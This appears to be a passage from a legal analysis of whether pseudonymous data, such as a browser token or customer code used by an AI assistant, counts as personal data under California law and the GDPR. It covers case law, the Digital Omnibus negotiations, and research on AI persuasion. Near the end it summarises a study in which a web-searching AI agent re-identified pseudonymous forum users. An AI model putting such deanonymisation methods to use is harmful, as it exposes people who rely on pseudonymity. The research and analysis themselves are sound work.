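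An earlier version of the bill referred to the weights of neural networks. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024), industry associations objected that weights are mathematical values from which a company cannot extract one individual's data, so it could not answer requests for access or deletion. The bill's author, Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan, replied that generative models can reproduce long passages of their training data. Bauer-Kahan also compared language models to zip files, arguing that a business could conceivably compress personal information into a model and send the model to a buyer, and that the law should treat this like selling a compressed spreadsheet. Bauer-Kahan then agreed to replace the reference to weights with the current wording.

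A model that recites someone's address discloses it just as a database would, but engineers cannot find and delete a person's row in a set of weights. The compromise avoids this dispute by referring to what a system can output. Francis, Do and Gray, in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*, note that the law does not define "system", which could include the interface and monitoring tools around a model. They cite a legislative analysis that suggests several ways to honour a deletion request, including filtering the system's output. They consider it an open question whether the model itself contains personal information. If it does, a filter might not be enough, and a company that bought a model could take on the same duties as one that bought a large database of personal information.

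AB 1008 makes little difference to 7f3a, whose notes are ordinary text in a database. It adds to the list of formats personal information can take, but still requires a link to someone. If a model trained on nameless chats repeated 7f3a's remark about a credit card being over its limit, the remark would be personal information only if it related to, described or could reasonably be linked with a particular consumer or household.

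### Regulations and enforcement since 2025

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA, which now calls itself CalPrivacy) writes the rules under the Act and shares enforcement with the attorney general. Its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), in force since 1 January 2026, define profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, such as their health, economic situation or predispositions. The notes on 7f3a fit this definition closely.

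However, the new rules on automated decisions apply only when a business uses the technology to make a "significant decision", which means providing or denying financial services, housing, education, work or healthcare, but not advertising. Leaving soft cheese out of a list of dinner ideas is not a significant decision, but the budgeting app would be making one if it let an AI model refuse customer C-2041 an instalment plan without human review. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

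Another rule in the regulations, more relevant to assistants, lets a business collect and use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for its purpose. That purpose must normally fit what the consumer reasonably expects. In one of the CPPA's examples, people who install a flashlight app do not expect it to collect their location. Someone who asks an assistant about nausea expects an answer, but may not expect the assistant to keep a lasting note about pregnancy. Under the regulations, what that person reasonably expects depends partly on how clearly the provider has explained its memory feature.

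Paul, Weiss' *California Privacy Updates Q1 2026* (2026) reports that enforcement actions in early 2026 instead targeted failures to implement opt-outs properly. Opting out will soon become easier, because a law signed in October 2025 requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal from 1 January 2027 (CalPrivacy, *Annual Report 2025*). The signal opts users out of having websites sell their information or share it for advertising based on their activity across different businesses. It can work without a name, since it comes from the browser, but it would not stop 7f3a's provider from keeping notes for its own use.

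The definitions look fairly stable for now. In July 2026, CalPrivacy's *Laws & Regulations* page listed no proposed regulations. It listed five topics at a preliminary stage, none of which was the meaning of personal information.

### How the scope differs from European law

The CCPA covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. It applies to for-profit businesses that have annual revenue above a threshold (originally $25 million, since adjusted), that buy, sell or share the information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. A small start-up could run 7f3a's assistant without selling or sharing the notes and fall outside the CCPA, whereas the GDPR has no size threshold. The CCPA also exempts much publicly available information, which the GDPR generally covers, but according to Bonta and Lee, an inference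 drawn from public records is still personal information.

California's law is clearer than the GDPR about recognising a device. Its own definitions protect 7f3a, whereas protection under the GDPR depends on a disputed recital and a draft by the EDPB. Johnston (2020) argues in *Individuation* that privacy law should protect people whom a company can distinguish but not identify, and welcomes the CCPA's use of "recognize" as a step in that direction.

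Johnston is more critical of the Act's definition of a device as an object that can connect to the internet or to another device, because someone can track a car by photographing its number plate even if the car connects to nothing. This gap does not affect an assistant in a web browser, and it is probably small even for cars, because a number plate can often be linked to an owner and so qualify as personal information anyway.

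The GDPR protects individuals, while the CCPA also covers information that someone can link only to a household. So if 7f3a's partner borrows the laptop, the provider cannot avoid the Act by saying that it doesn't know which of them is typing. Johnston's main objection is that giving rights to a household creates practical problems. It was unclear how a household could prove its identity, and one member might use a request to obtain information and harm another. The Act also used "family" in some places and "household" in others without reconciling the two.

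Later amendments dealt with part of this criticism. The Act now defines a household as consumers who live at the same address and share devices or services, and section 1798.145(p) exempts household data from the rights to see, correct and delete information. The Act still defines a family separately, as only parents or guardians and their children under 18. The user and the partner are therefore a household now, but would become a family only when the child was born. Johnston proposed applying privacy rules to household data but allowing access only to people who could show that they were the individual concerned, held the household's account or represented all its members. According to Johnston, European law already accepts that a link to a household can be enough, so the two laws may differ less in practice than in wording.

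The laws also differ on information that only a third party can link to a person. After *EDPS v SRB*, a European court considers what means the particular holder can reasonably use to identify the person, including help from others. The CCPA covers information that "could reasonably be linked" to a consumer, without specifying by whom. This difference hardly matters for C-2041, because the code is a customer number or a unique pseudonym that lets the model provider recognise the customer each time, even if only the budgeting app knows the name. If the provider works for the app under a contract that meets the Act's conditions, it is a "service provider" and may not use the chats for its own purposes.

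The missing words would matter more for data like the comments Deloitte received, whose codes did not let it recognise anyone later. If a Californian company sent such comments to a consultancy and kept the key, the consultancy could argue that only its own ability to link the comments to people should count. But to rely on the exemption for deidentified information, it would also need to have promised publicly not to reidentify the commenters.

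## The case that distinguishing a person is enough

California law protects user 7f3a because it explicitly mentions cookies and recognition. The GDPR is less explicit, but several writers argue that European law should protect the same user. Some think it already does, while others want legislators to extend it.

Suppose the provider learned that user 7f3a was named Anna Novak. The name would let it do little more to her than it can now, because the token already lets it load the notes about debt and pregnancy on every visit and adapt its answers to them. If it lost the token but kept her name in a file, it would no longer recognise her when she came back. The provider's power over her comes almost entirely from the token, so a law that applied only when the provider knew her name would leave most of that power unregulated.

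### A name as one identifier among many

Zuiderveen Borgesius made this case about online advertising. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. Data-protection law exists to secure fairness and protect fundamental rights, including privacy, when organisations use information about individuals.
2. A company that tracks, profiles and targets someone through a cookie creates the risks that this law is meant to control, whether or not it knows the person's name.
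3. A name is only one of the identifiers a company can attach to a profile, and for targeting it is seldom the best one.
4. The law should therefore cover data that a company uses to single someone out, even if nobody can add a name.

The risks Zuiderveen Borgesius describes begin before any advert appears. People who expect to be monitored may hesitate to read about diseases or politics. They don't know what a company has collected or who receives it, and large commercial databases attract both thieves and the police. Companies also sort people into categories, and he found marketing firms that offered advertisers ones such as "disabled/handicapped". All these risks apply to an AI assistant, perhaps more strongly, since people type their worries into it directly.

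Names help with some tasks, such as matching a supermarket loyalty card to an online profile, but a phone number is better for messaging someone and a cookie is better for tracking them across the web. Names are also not unique, so a provider that searched its database for Anna Novak might find several people's notes. Many companies could easily add names to their advertising profiles but don't.

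The companies' own marketing supports him on this point. Kemp (2022), in *A Rose by Any Other Unique Identifier*, describes publishers, data brokers and advertising firms whose privacy policies reassure consumers that the data does not include their name or email address. Many of these firms tell advertisers that they can track and influence millions of individual consumers without those details.

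The argument is weakest where it moves from the law's purpose to its text. The GDPR covers "identifiable" people, and a court can't ignore that word just because a wider one would serve the purpose better. Zuiderveen Borgesius relies on the Court of Justice's statements that the 1995 directive aimed at a "high level" of protection and that fundamental rights guide its interpretation. This is a respectable way to choose between two readings the text allows, and Recital 26 does allow two. It would not help much against a clear judgment the other way, and he published the article in 2016, while *Breyer* was still pending.

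He also argues that adding a name is often easy, a point that even supporters of a narrow reading could accept. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, gender and postcode together were unique for 87% of the US population. But if this were the only reason to protect 7f3a, singling out would add nothing to the ordinary test of whether someone could find the name. His wider claim is about the rare profile that nobody could realistically attach a name to.

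Zuiderveen Borgesius also answers several objections. One is that companies will stop replacing names with codes if the law applies to them anyway. He replies that the law also requires good security, and that codes limit the damage when data leaks. That is true, but these reasons give companies a weaker incentive than the prospect of escaping the law altogether. Another objection is that regulation harms innovation. He answers that the law permits most processing under conditions, and that economists have not shown whether more or less privacy protection makes society richer. He also discusses the worry that almost everything would become personal data, which has since become a large debate of its own.

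The GDPR's history gives some support to the view that distinguishing a person is enough. During negotiations, Yahoo, Amazon and the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, lobbied for lighter rules on data about individuals without names attached. The European Parliament's 2014 text included a lighter regime for pseudonymous data, but the final regulation treats pseudonymisation mainly as a security measure. So the legislators considered substantially relaxing the rules for companies that removed names and largely decided against it, although they did not say what should happen when no separate list of names exists.

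If an advertising network builds one profile from everyone who uses a computer in an internet café, he thinks the profile is probably not personal data, because it does not relate to an individual. The laptop that 7f3a shares with a partner is a harder case, but most of the notes still concern one person. He also accepts that general statistics fall outside the law until a company applies them to someone, as the EDPB later did with its example of old bank loans.

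### Five ways to identify someone

Most of the debate concerns how likely identification has to be. In *From knowing by name to targeting* (2022), the legal scholar Purtova points out that the debate should first settle what identifying a person means. An identifiable person is one whom others could identify, so nobody can judge the likelihood without knowing what counts as identifying them.

In ordinary English, "identifying" someone can mean establishing who they are, but also recognising them or distinguishing them from others. According to research that Purtova cites, the equivalent words in at least 14 other official language versions of the GDPR have a similar range of meanings. In its 2007 opinion, the Working Party also gave the term this broad meaning. Purtova separates five practices that fit this meaning. Four come from earlier work by the legal scholar Ronald Leenes, and Purtova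 added the fifth, targeting.

| Type | How it works | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | A register connects an identifier to a named person | The budgeting app finds C-2041's name in its customer table |
| Recognition | A token or set of features shows that this is someone already known | The provider reads the token 7f3a and loads the notes |
| Session | A temporary identifier follows someone through a single interaction | A short-lived cookie holds one conversation together |
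| Classification | Someone assigns a person to an existing group | The software labels the user "probably pregnant" |
| Targeting | Someone picks out one individual at a single moment, with no need to recognise them later | A model adapts its reply to the details one stranger has just typed |

The keyed profile of 7f3a is a clear case of recognition, which Purtova illustrates with persistent cookies. A cloakroom ticket works the same way. It distinguishes one guest from the rest, so the attendant can return the right coat without asking for a name. 7f3a's case involves no look-up unless the user reveals a name or someone else supplies one.

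The same identifier can support different types of identification for different companies. The budgeting app can use C-2041 as a look-up identifier because it has the customer table, while the outside model provider can use it only as a recognition identifier.

Classification is the exception in Purtova's scheme, because it does not normally distinguish anyone. Labelling a user "probably pregnant" doesn't tell them apart from the thousands of others with the same label. Classification can distinguish someone in a small enough setting, such as a classroom where only one pupil has red hair. The label can also become personal data when a company attaches it to someone it has distinguished in another way, as the provider does when it files the label under the token.

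The typology shows that look-up is only one of five ways to pick people out, but not that the law should treat all five alike, and Purtova doesn't claim that it does. Look-up and recognition let a company treat people according to what they did months ago, while targeting leaves no record of them. Purtova suggests that such different practices may need different kinds of protection, and that the GDPR may not provide all of them.

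### A second reading of *Breyer*

*Breyer* is the main obstacle to this argument. An IP address exists to distinguish one connection from another, but the Court did not treat the visitor as *identified* by it. The Court therefore seems to have meant that only a link to someone's civil identity would make them identified.

Purtova tries to avoid this conclusion by focusing on Patrick Breyer's complaint, which was that the German websites kept his IP address after his visit ended. During the visit, the address linked directly to the person at the keyboard, since the site used it to deliver the page. Once he disconnected, the address no longer pointed to him, and the site needed the internet provider's records to restore the link. On this reading, the Court's remark applies only to stored addresses, and a visitor may well be identified while still on the site.

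The Court's explanation makes this difficult, because an address reveals no more about the computer's owner during a visit than after it. However, the Court called the point "common ground", meaning that nobody in the case disputed it. The judges did not have to choose between competing meanings of identification, so a later court could fairly treat the remark as weak authority.

Purtova also argues that the contextual reading is necessary because of the Court's principle of "effective and complete protection" for the people whose data organisations use. In the judgments cited for this principle, the Court uses it to decide who counts as a controller. Extending it to the meaning of identification would be natural, but the Court would still have to do so.

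The reading works better for 7f3a than for Breyer, because the token stays in the browser and restores the connection on the next visit without anyone's help. Purtova would probably say that the notes concern an identifiable person even between visits, because the provider keeps them to distinguish that person again.

English judges have accepted the broad meaning in two cases that Purtova discusses, though neither binds the Court of Justice. In *Vidal-Hall v Google* (2015), on Google's use of cookies and browser data, the Court of Appeal took the view, at a preliminary stage, that data identify a person if they "individuate" that person, even if they do not name them. In *Bridges* (2019), police in South Wales had scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watch list. Edward Bridges did not match anyone on the list, but the High Court held that the police had processed his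 personal data, because the system had to distinguish his face from all the others before comparing it. *Vidal-Hall* is the closer precedent for 7f3a, since a face can lead to a name far more easily than a browser token can.

### Johnston's proposal for a separate trigger

Johnston, a privacy consultant in Australia, doubts that interpreting existing law will be enough. Johnston argues that privacy laws exist to protect people, and that someone can hurt a person without ever knowing who they are, but most of these laws assume that people are safe if nobody can identify them. The GDPR goes further than most, but Johnston thinks that even its references to online identifiers and singling out cover only people whom someone could eventually identify, as in *Breyer*. Johnston therefore argues that legislators should expressly protect people nobody can identify.

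Johnston uses the word *individuation* to mean the ability to distinguish a person from others and then track, target or act on them, even if their identity is unknown or unknowable. The proposal has six parts, three of which are definitions. The most important would extend the definition of personal data beyond people who are identified or identifiable to anyone "able to be discerned or recognised as an individual distinct from others", whether or not their identity can be established.

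Under the next part, it is enough that someone could track, locate, contact or target the person or a device linked to them, connect them to other data about them, or profile them in order to make a decision about them. Such decisions include "the provision or withholding of information, content, advertisements or offers". Another part defines devices broadly enough to include cars and pacemakers as well as phones. The remaining parts cover access rights, households and enforcement.

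Johnston was thinking of news feeds, prices and job adverts, but the definition also fits an AI assistant well. When the assistant leaves soft cheese out of its dinner ideas because of a stored note, it withholds information from one person on the basis of a profile. Under this definition, no one would need to argue about Recital 26.

The definition may also cover more than Johnston intends. Johnston wants to exclude cookies that a website needs during a single visit and does not use for tracking afterwards. But a website can use such a cookie to distinguish one visitor from the others and decide what to send them, and the proposed text does not expressly exempt it. A legislature that adopted the wording would probably have to add an exemption, and would then have to decide how to treat an AI assistant that personalises only the current conversation.

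Data-protection law could cover singling people out without banning it. Johnston accepts that singling someone out to prevent fraud differs from doing so to sell them something, and would leave that distinction to the detailed rules on permitted purposes. The practical difference between Johnston's position and Purtova's has shrunk in Europe since 2020 because the EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines largely adopt the wide reading, though a statute would be more secure than draft guidelines.

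### Laws that come close

Johnston found that California's Act and three other instruments from 2017 to 2019 had moved towards individuation. China's information security standard of 2017 included data that "can reflect the activities of a natural person", which the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf and the lawyer Scott Livingston read as covering people the data do not identify. Nigeria's data-protection regulation of 2019 covered information that someone could use to "identify, contact, or locate a single person". ISO 27701, an international standard for managing privacy, included data with a direct or indirect link to an individual, whether or not anyone could identify them.

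None of the four uses Johnston's test of being recognisable as distinct from others. Nigeria's comes close because it includes people whom someone can merely contact, and a provider can contact 7f3a whenever the browser returns. California's Act, the only statute among the four, relies on links and recognition.

The Netherlands took a narrower approach. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius, by 2016 Dutch telecommunications law contained a presumption that using tracking cookies for behavioural targeting involves personal data, which spares the regulator from proving this in every case. But the presumption concerned tracking for targeted marketing, so it would not clearly cover an assistant that used its token only to improve its own answers.

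When Johnston wrote in 2020, Australia's Privacy Act covered only information about an "identified individual" or one who was "reasonably identifiable". The country's privacy regulator had already acknowledged in 2017 that someone can cause harm by knowing a person's attributes without knowing their identity.

### Harm to people whom nobody has named

All three writers assume that harm does not depend on a name, and some of the evidence for this is strong. Johnston describes a public release of Melbourne travel-card records with the identities removed. Researchers showed that the records could reveal where young children regularly travelled without an adult. A predator could use such a pattern to find a child without learning who the child was, though this was a risk rather than an actual attack.

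Location data also lets companies and campaigners reach people through their phones without needing to know who they are. In 2020 the Singaporean company Near analysed the movements of workers from a Melbourne abattoir with a COVID-19 outbreak, using what it called anonymous data from phone apps. It also said it could message people who had been in high-risk areas. Anti-abortion activists in the United States have used similar technology to show adverts to women as they entered clinics.

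Johnston's best-known example is less convincing. In an experiment that became public in 2014, Facebook and researchers at Cornell University altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether emotions spread between people. The researchers argued that they held no identifiable data because they did not know who the users were, and Cornell's review board decided that no ethical review was needed. The example shows how a focus on identity can lead an institution to overlook a risk to people. But Facebook required its users to register under their own names, as Zuiderveen Borgesius notes, so it could identify most of them. Data-protection law would therefore have applied to Facebook whether or not distinguishing a person is enough.

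Some harms depend on a name, or at least become much more likely with one. An employer who reads a leaked file that identifies a pregnant user only as 7f3a can't use it to dismiss her. Zuiderveen Borgesius himself accepts that a leak of nameless profiles is less dangerous for the people in them. The premise is therefore true only in a weaker form. Removing the name reduces harms from outsiders but does little about harms from the service itself, such as a worse offer, a hidden advert or a manipulative answer. For a keyed profile this weaker premise may be enough, because the provider controls the service and recognises the user each time.

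### Persuasion by models that know a few facts

Manipulative answers are the easiest harm for researchers to test in AI models. Several experiments have given models people's personal attributes, but not their names, and measured whether this made the models more persuasive.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 short online debates with 900 participants. Each participant debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4, arguing for or against a proposition, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the debates the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

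When GPT-4 had these six facts, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%) than with a human opponent who did not have them. Without the facts, GPT-4 had no statistically significant advantage over human opponents, and the facts did not help the humans.

The 81.2% figure combines two changes, from a human to GPT-4 and from no personal data to some, so it doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with personal data and GPT-4 without it. The original article reported a significant difference here too, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, published in September 2026, withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The estimated advantage is 48.7%, but the interval runs from a 2.9% disadvantage to a 127.6% advantage. With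 about 150 debates in each of the two groups, the experiment was too small to show whether personalisation helped a great deal or not at all.

A much larger study suggests the effect is small. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial opinion and a written explanation of it. In the other two, the researchers added nine demographic and political details and used all this information to train either the model itself or a second model that chose the most persuasive reply.

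Across all three methods, personalisation moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on a 100-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than one point. A model that the researchers told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, about twenty times the effect of personalisation, and one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.60.

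Earlier results were mixed as well. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) confirm that they found no benefit from tailoring written political messages to people's demographic attributes, but they expect other experiments to find one. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, suggests that researchers should ask which kinds of personalisation work and by how much, since a model given personal data need not use it.

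These experiments don't quite test the effect of notes like those on 7f3a. Knowing someone's age and party may not help much in an argument about school uniforms, but a lender could gain a great deal from knowing that someone is in debt and expecting a child. An assistant also gathers facts over months, from a user who may not realise it is keeping them. Such a profile would plausibly have a larger effect, but neither Salvi and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues measured it. They also did not compare a model that knew a participant's name with one that did not, so they can't show directly that a name adds nothing.

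The larger study is a problem for anyone who defends the individuation test mainly as a protection against manipulation. If a model persuades people almost as well when it knows nothing about them, a law on personal data won't reduce its persuasive power much, however broadly legislators define personal data. Harms that require a profile are a stronger reason for the test. The provider can charge 7f3a more because of the debt, or reveal the pregnancy to a partner who borrows the laptop, only if it has stored those notes and can find them again.

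## The case for requiring a realistic route to identity

Someone who accepts that the provider could use its notes against user 7f3a may still think data-protection law is the wrong remedy. They may hold that information should be personal data only for a holder who could realistically learn whose it is. On this view, the provider would owe 7f3a nothing under the GDPR until it had a practical way to learn that 7f3a is Anna Novak.

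This view depends on two claims: that only the particular holder's means should count, and that identifying people means finding out who they are. The business groups and think tanks that defend the view argue mostly for the first claim and assume the second, although 7f3a's case depends on the second.

### Cost, certainty and an incentive to leave names out

A recipe website might store a random number in each browser to remember who wants grams instead of cups. The number distinguishes one visitor from the rest, and the site treats that visitor differently. If this makes the number personal data, the site must have a legal basis for using it, explain it in a privacy notice, and respond to any visitor who asks for a copy, though it is hard to see whom these duties protect.

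In *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data-policy think tank, argues that an overly broad reading of "personal data" doesn't protect people better, because it diverts "finite compliance resources" from the risks that matter to them. A privacy officer documenting the grams cookie has less time for the customer database with the weak password. The GDPR reduces this problem by tying some duties, such as security, to the level of risk, but its basic duties would still apply to the cookie.

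The duties can even backfire. Suppose Anna Novak emails the provider to ask for everything it holds about her, but her name and address match nothing in the database. The provider could accept the token as proof, but then her partner could use the shared laptop to request her file and read about the pregnancy. Or it could start collecting names to check future requests, which would make every user easier to identify.

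The GDPR already deals with much of this. Under Article 11, a company that doesn't need to identify people for its purposes need not collect extra information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, most individual rights, including access and deletion, do not apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible. The company would still need a legal basis and adequate security.

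Article 11 is also a difficulty for this view, because it allows for a company holding personal data about someone it is "not in a position to identify". A supporter could reply that the article covers companies that could reasonably obtain the missing information but have not. That reply is plausible, but it means the article would apply to few cases.

Supporters also want a clearer rule, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), another think tank, argued for one to the Commission in March 2026. According to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), ICLE wants the legal test to be whether the particular organisation holding the data can realistically identify someone. A company can judge this more confidently than what anyone anywhere might do, because it knows its own databases better than those of strangers. "Distinguishing someone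 within a given context" is vaguer still, since every web server has to distinguish its visitors to send each one the right page.

But a test based on each holder's means creates its own uncertainties. The EDPB's *Report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation of 12 December 2025* records a warning that such case-by-case assessment would be very burdensome, especially for smaller organisations. Participants pointed out that the answer can change when a holder receives new data or passes the data on, and that a recipient may have contracts with other companies that the sender knows nothing about. The singling-out test is easier to apply to a keyed profile. The provider of 7f3a's assistant only has to check whether it stores a token, whereas a means-based test would require it to keep checking whether the user had pasted in identifying information, such as a CV.

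The incentive argument is stronger. Zuiderveen Borgesius replied that companies would still use codes for security, but codes can do more than that when two companies are involved. The budgeting app sends C-2041 instead of a name, so the outside model provider doesn't know who is asking about an overdraft. If the provider had exactly the same duties either way, neither company would gain much legally from using the code. Lighter duties would reward them for withholding the name, which limits what the provider can do.

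In the case of 7f3a, the same reward would go to a company that had given up nothing it needed. The provider never wanted a name, because the token is enough to profile the user. Exempting it would encourage companies to leave names out of their profiles, but not to do less profiling.

Participants at the Board's event also did not agree on whether singling someone out implies identifying them, or the reverse. Of the 115 participants, 61 came from companies and business associations, 17 from law firms, 14 from universities and 8 from NGOs and consumer organisations. The request to reconsider the singling-out criterion came up in a discussion of online advertising, and the EDPB does not record who made it. Many participants thought that only lawful, proportionate and foreseeable ways of identifying someone should count. Several wanted to exclude illegal attacks such as hacking, but others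 replied that nobody can simply disregard hackers.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission tried to write into the GDPR the claim that identifiability depends on the holder's own means. It did so in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU laws on data, cookies and cybersecurity proposed on 19 November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, pseudonymised data would not be personal data for an entity without the means to re-identify the person concerned. The GDPR's obligations would then not apply to that entity, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff in *The Digital Omnibus*. Mateiciuc (2026), in *Redefining 'Personal Data' in the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, calls the new definition a "relative, entity-specific approach to identifiability". A new Article 41a would have let the Commission set criteria for adequate pseudonymisation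 through secondary legislation.

The proposal would have helped the outside model provider more than the provider of 7f3a's assistant. The model provider could have argued that the budgeting app's customer table was irrelevant because it could not access the table. That argument would not have helped 7f3a's provider, which has no such table. It would still have had to persuade a court that recognising a browser is not a way of identifying its user, and a rule about whose means of identification count does not settle that. In practice, the new wording would probably still have helped 7f3a's provider, because it could have presented the whole dispute as one about re-identification.

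The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the new definition in their Joint Opinion 2/2026. In the EDPB's summary, *Digital Omnibus*, they "strongly urge" the legislators not to adopt it. They objected that it was much more than a technical amendment, clearly went beyond the Court's case law, and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. They also didn't want the Commission to decide by secondary legislation when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because that decision determines where data-protection law applies.

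The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes the regulators' further objection that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not". They expected the negative wording to increase legal uncertainty, which challenges one of the supporters' own arguments. The complaint about case law is more debatable, because the Court did accept in *SRB* that pseudonymised data may not be personal for a recipient. However, that finding depends on the safeguards in each case, and the Commission wanted to turn it into a general definition.

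In the Council of the EU, the member states largely sided with the regulators. Their first compromise deleted the revised definition and Article 41a, which Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR* described as burying the Commission's hopes of reopening the regulation. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) restated the existing definition in a recital. Business Federations from the D9+ countries (2026), representing employers in eleven member states, protested that the text of 20 February removed some of the package's most important simplifications.

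In written comments to the Council of the EU (2026) in March, France welcomed the return to the current definition "as interpreted by" the Court in its latest case law. Poland also welcomed the deletion but remained open to addressing the topic in another way. The relative approach remained in the text, however. In a draft with German comments from the same month, the Council of the EU (2026) proposed guidelines on when pseudonymised data "may no longer constitute personal data for certain entities".

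The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, says that most delegations wanted to leave the definition alone. The Presidency, the member state that chairs the negotiations, proposed a fuller substitute, a new Article 29a. It would move parts of Recitals 26 and 28 into the body of the GDPR, including the test of means reasonably likely to be used. It would also require the EDPB to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation can effectively prevent people other than the controller from identifying someone. The opinion would not bind companies or national authorities, but could eventually lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

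For 7f3a, much would depend on which of Recital 26's words moved into an article. The note's explanation of Article 29a doesn't mention the recital's example of singling out. If that example moved, the wide reading would have firmer support than a recital can give. If the legislators copied the sentence but left out the example, companies would argue that the omission was deliberate.

The rest of the Council's negotiations were slow. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a further revision in May added recitals about the Board's opinion. The Council had planned to agree its position at the end of June, but took the item off the agenda when eight member states led by Germany asked for more time. In *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Czech technology association AAVIT reports that it and more than 30 other industry groups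 had appealed for changes and welcomed the delay. An attempt to agree a position on 7 October, under the Irish Presidency, also failed.

The member states' ambassadors agreed a negotiating mandate on 21 October 2026, in a 179-page text numbered 14756/26. Press accounts seem to conflict. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and added an amendment on pseudonymisation. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) gives the same account. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, describes "a relative definition of personal data" backed by a new article on pseudonymisation. Both accounts are probably right, because the definition's wording stays the same and, since *SRB*, has already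 allowed data to be personal for one holder and not for another.

The mandate could matter to 7f3a in another way. In April the Presidency wanted to drop a Commission clause on using personal data for AI, because authorities already allowed AI developers to rely on a "legitimate interest". The clause returned in the October text as Article 88bis. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that processing "in the context of AI" would now automatically be lawful and that the clause's safeguards add nothing to existing law. This is a campaign group's reading, and the GDPR has stricter rules for health data such as the note about pregnancy. But if noyb is even partly right, a provider whose notes were ruled to be personal data could still easily justify keeping many of them.

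Parliament has equal say over the final text and has not yet adopted a position. Almost all its political groups criticised the Commission's plans at an early meeting, according to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*. Marina Kaljurand, an Estonian member who is helping to draft Parliament's position, said the reform should not amend the definition of personal data (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*). But members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Rijo reports that noyb counted 248 from the European People's Party, the largest group, that it thought would weaken privacy.

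*Digital Omnibus*, published on 7 December 2026 by the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that negotiations in Parliament had paused because of disagreements within the EPP. The federation is lobbying for changes to the Omnibus package. Talks between Parliament and the Council can begin only when Parliament has a position, so for now the Omnibus remains a proposal and the GDPR's original definition applies. The Commission's version of the definition has few powerful supporters left, but the EPP's split makes it too early to rule out that some form of it will be adopted.

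### How far *SRB* supports the view

Without new legislation, supporters of this requirement have to rely on the Court. *SRB* is their best authority because the Court did not treat Deloitte's unique codes as enough to identify the commenters.

Unlike Deloitte, an assistant acts on each person individually, but a supporter of the requirement can argue that this difference is irrelevant. How a provider uses its notes helps to show that they relate to 7f3a, which the law also requires and nobody disputes here, but it doesn't show that the provider can identify 7f3a. The Court asked whether Deloitte could trace comments to their authors, not what Deloitte wanted to do with the comments.

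This is a good reply to the claim that influencing a person is in itself a way of identifying them, but it works less well against the argument that recognising a returning person identifies them. To treat the same person differently on two occasions, a company has to find that person again, and its ability to do so is part of its means, whatever its purposes are. Deloitte had no such ability, so the Court did not need to decide whether this kind of recognition counts as identification.

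7f3a's provider also differs from Deloitte in how it obtained its data. The question in *SRB* was when a recipient may disregard a link that only another organisation can make. 7f3a's provider collected its notes from the user, issued the token and looks it up on each visit, so no other organisation holds a key that the provider lacks. In that respect it is more like the SRB than like Deloitte, except that the SRB knew the names.

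The outside model provider in the budgeting case is much closer to Deloitte's position, at least if it acts for its own purposes and answers each message without storing a profile. A court that followed *SRB* might well find that such a provider holds no personal data. The comparison would no longer hold if the provider kept a file on C-2041 to consult whenever that code reappeared.

Even the model provider would have to meet the Court's condition that it cannot trace people by cross-checking against other sources. The budgeting app can keep its customer table private, but it can't as easily control what its customers type. A customer who mentions working at the only veterinary clinic in a small town has given the provider a detail it could search for.

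### Whether nameless text stays nameless

People who write under a pseudonym have long relied on how much work it takes to identify them. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have made that work easy. Broadly, the software summarised what a person had revealed in writing, looked for real people who fitted the summary, and checked the most promising candidates.

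In one experiment, the researchers selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, then gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for the rest, so 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

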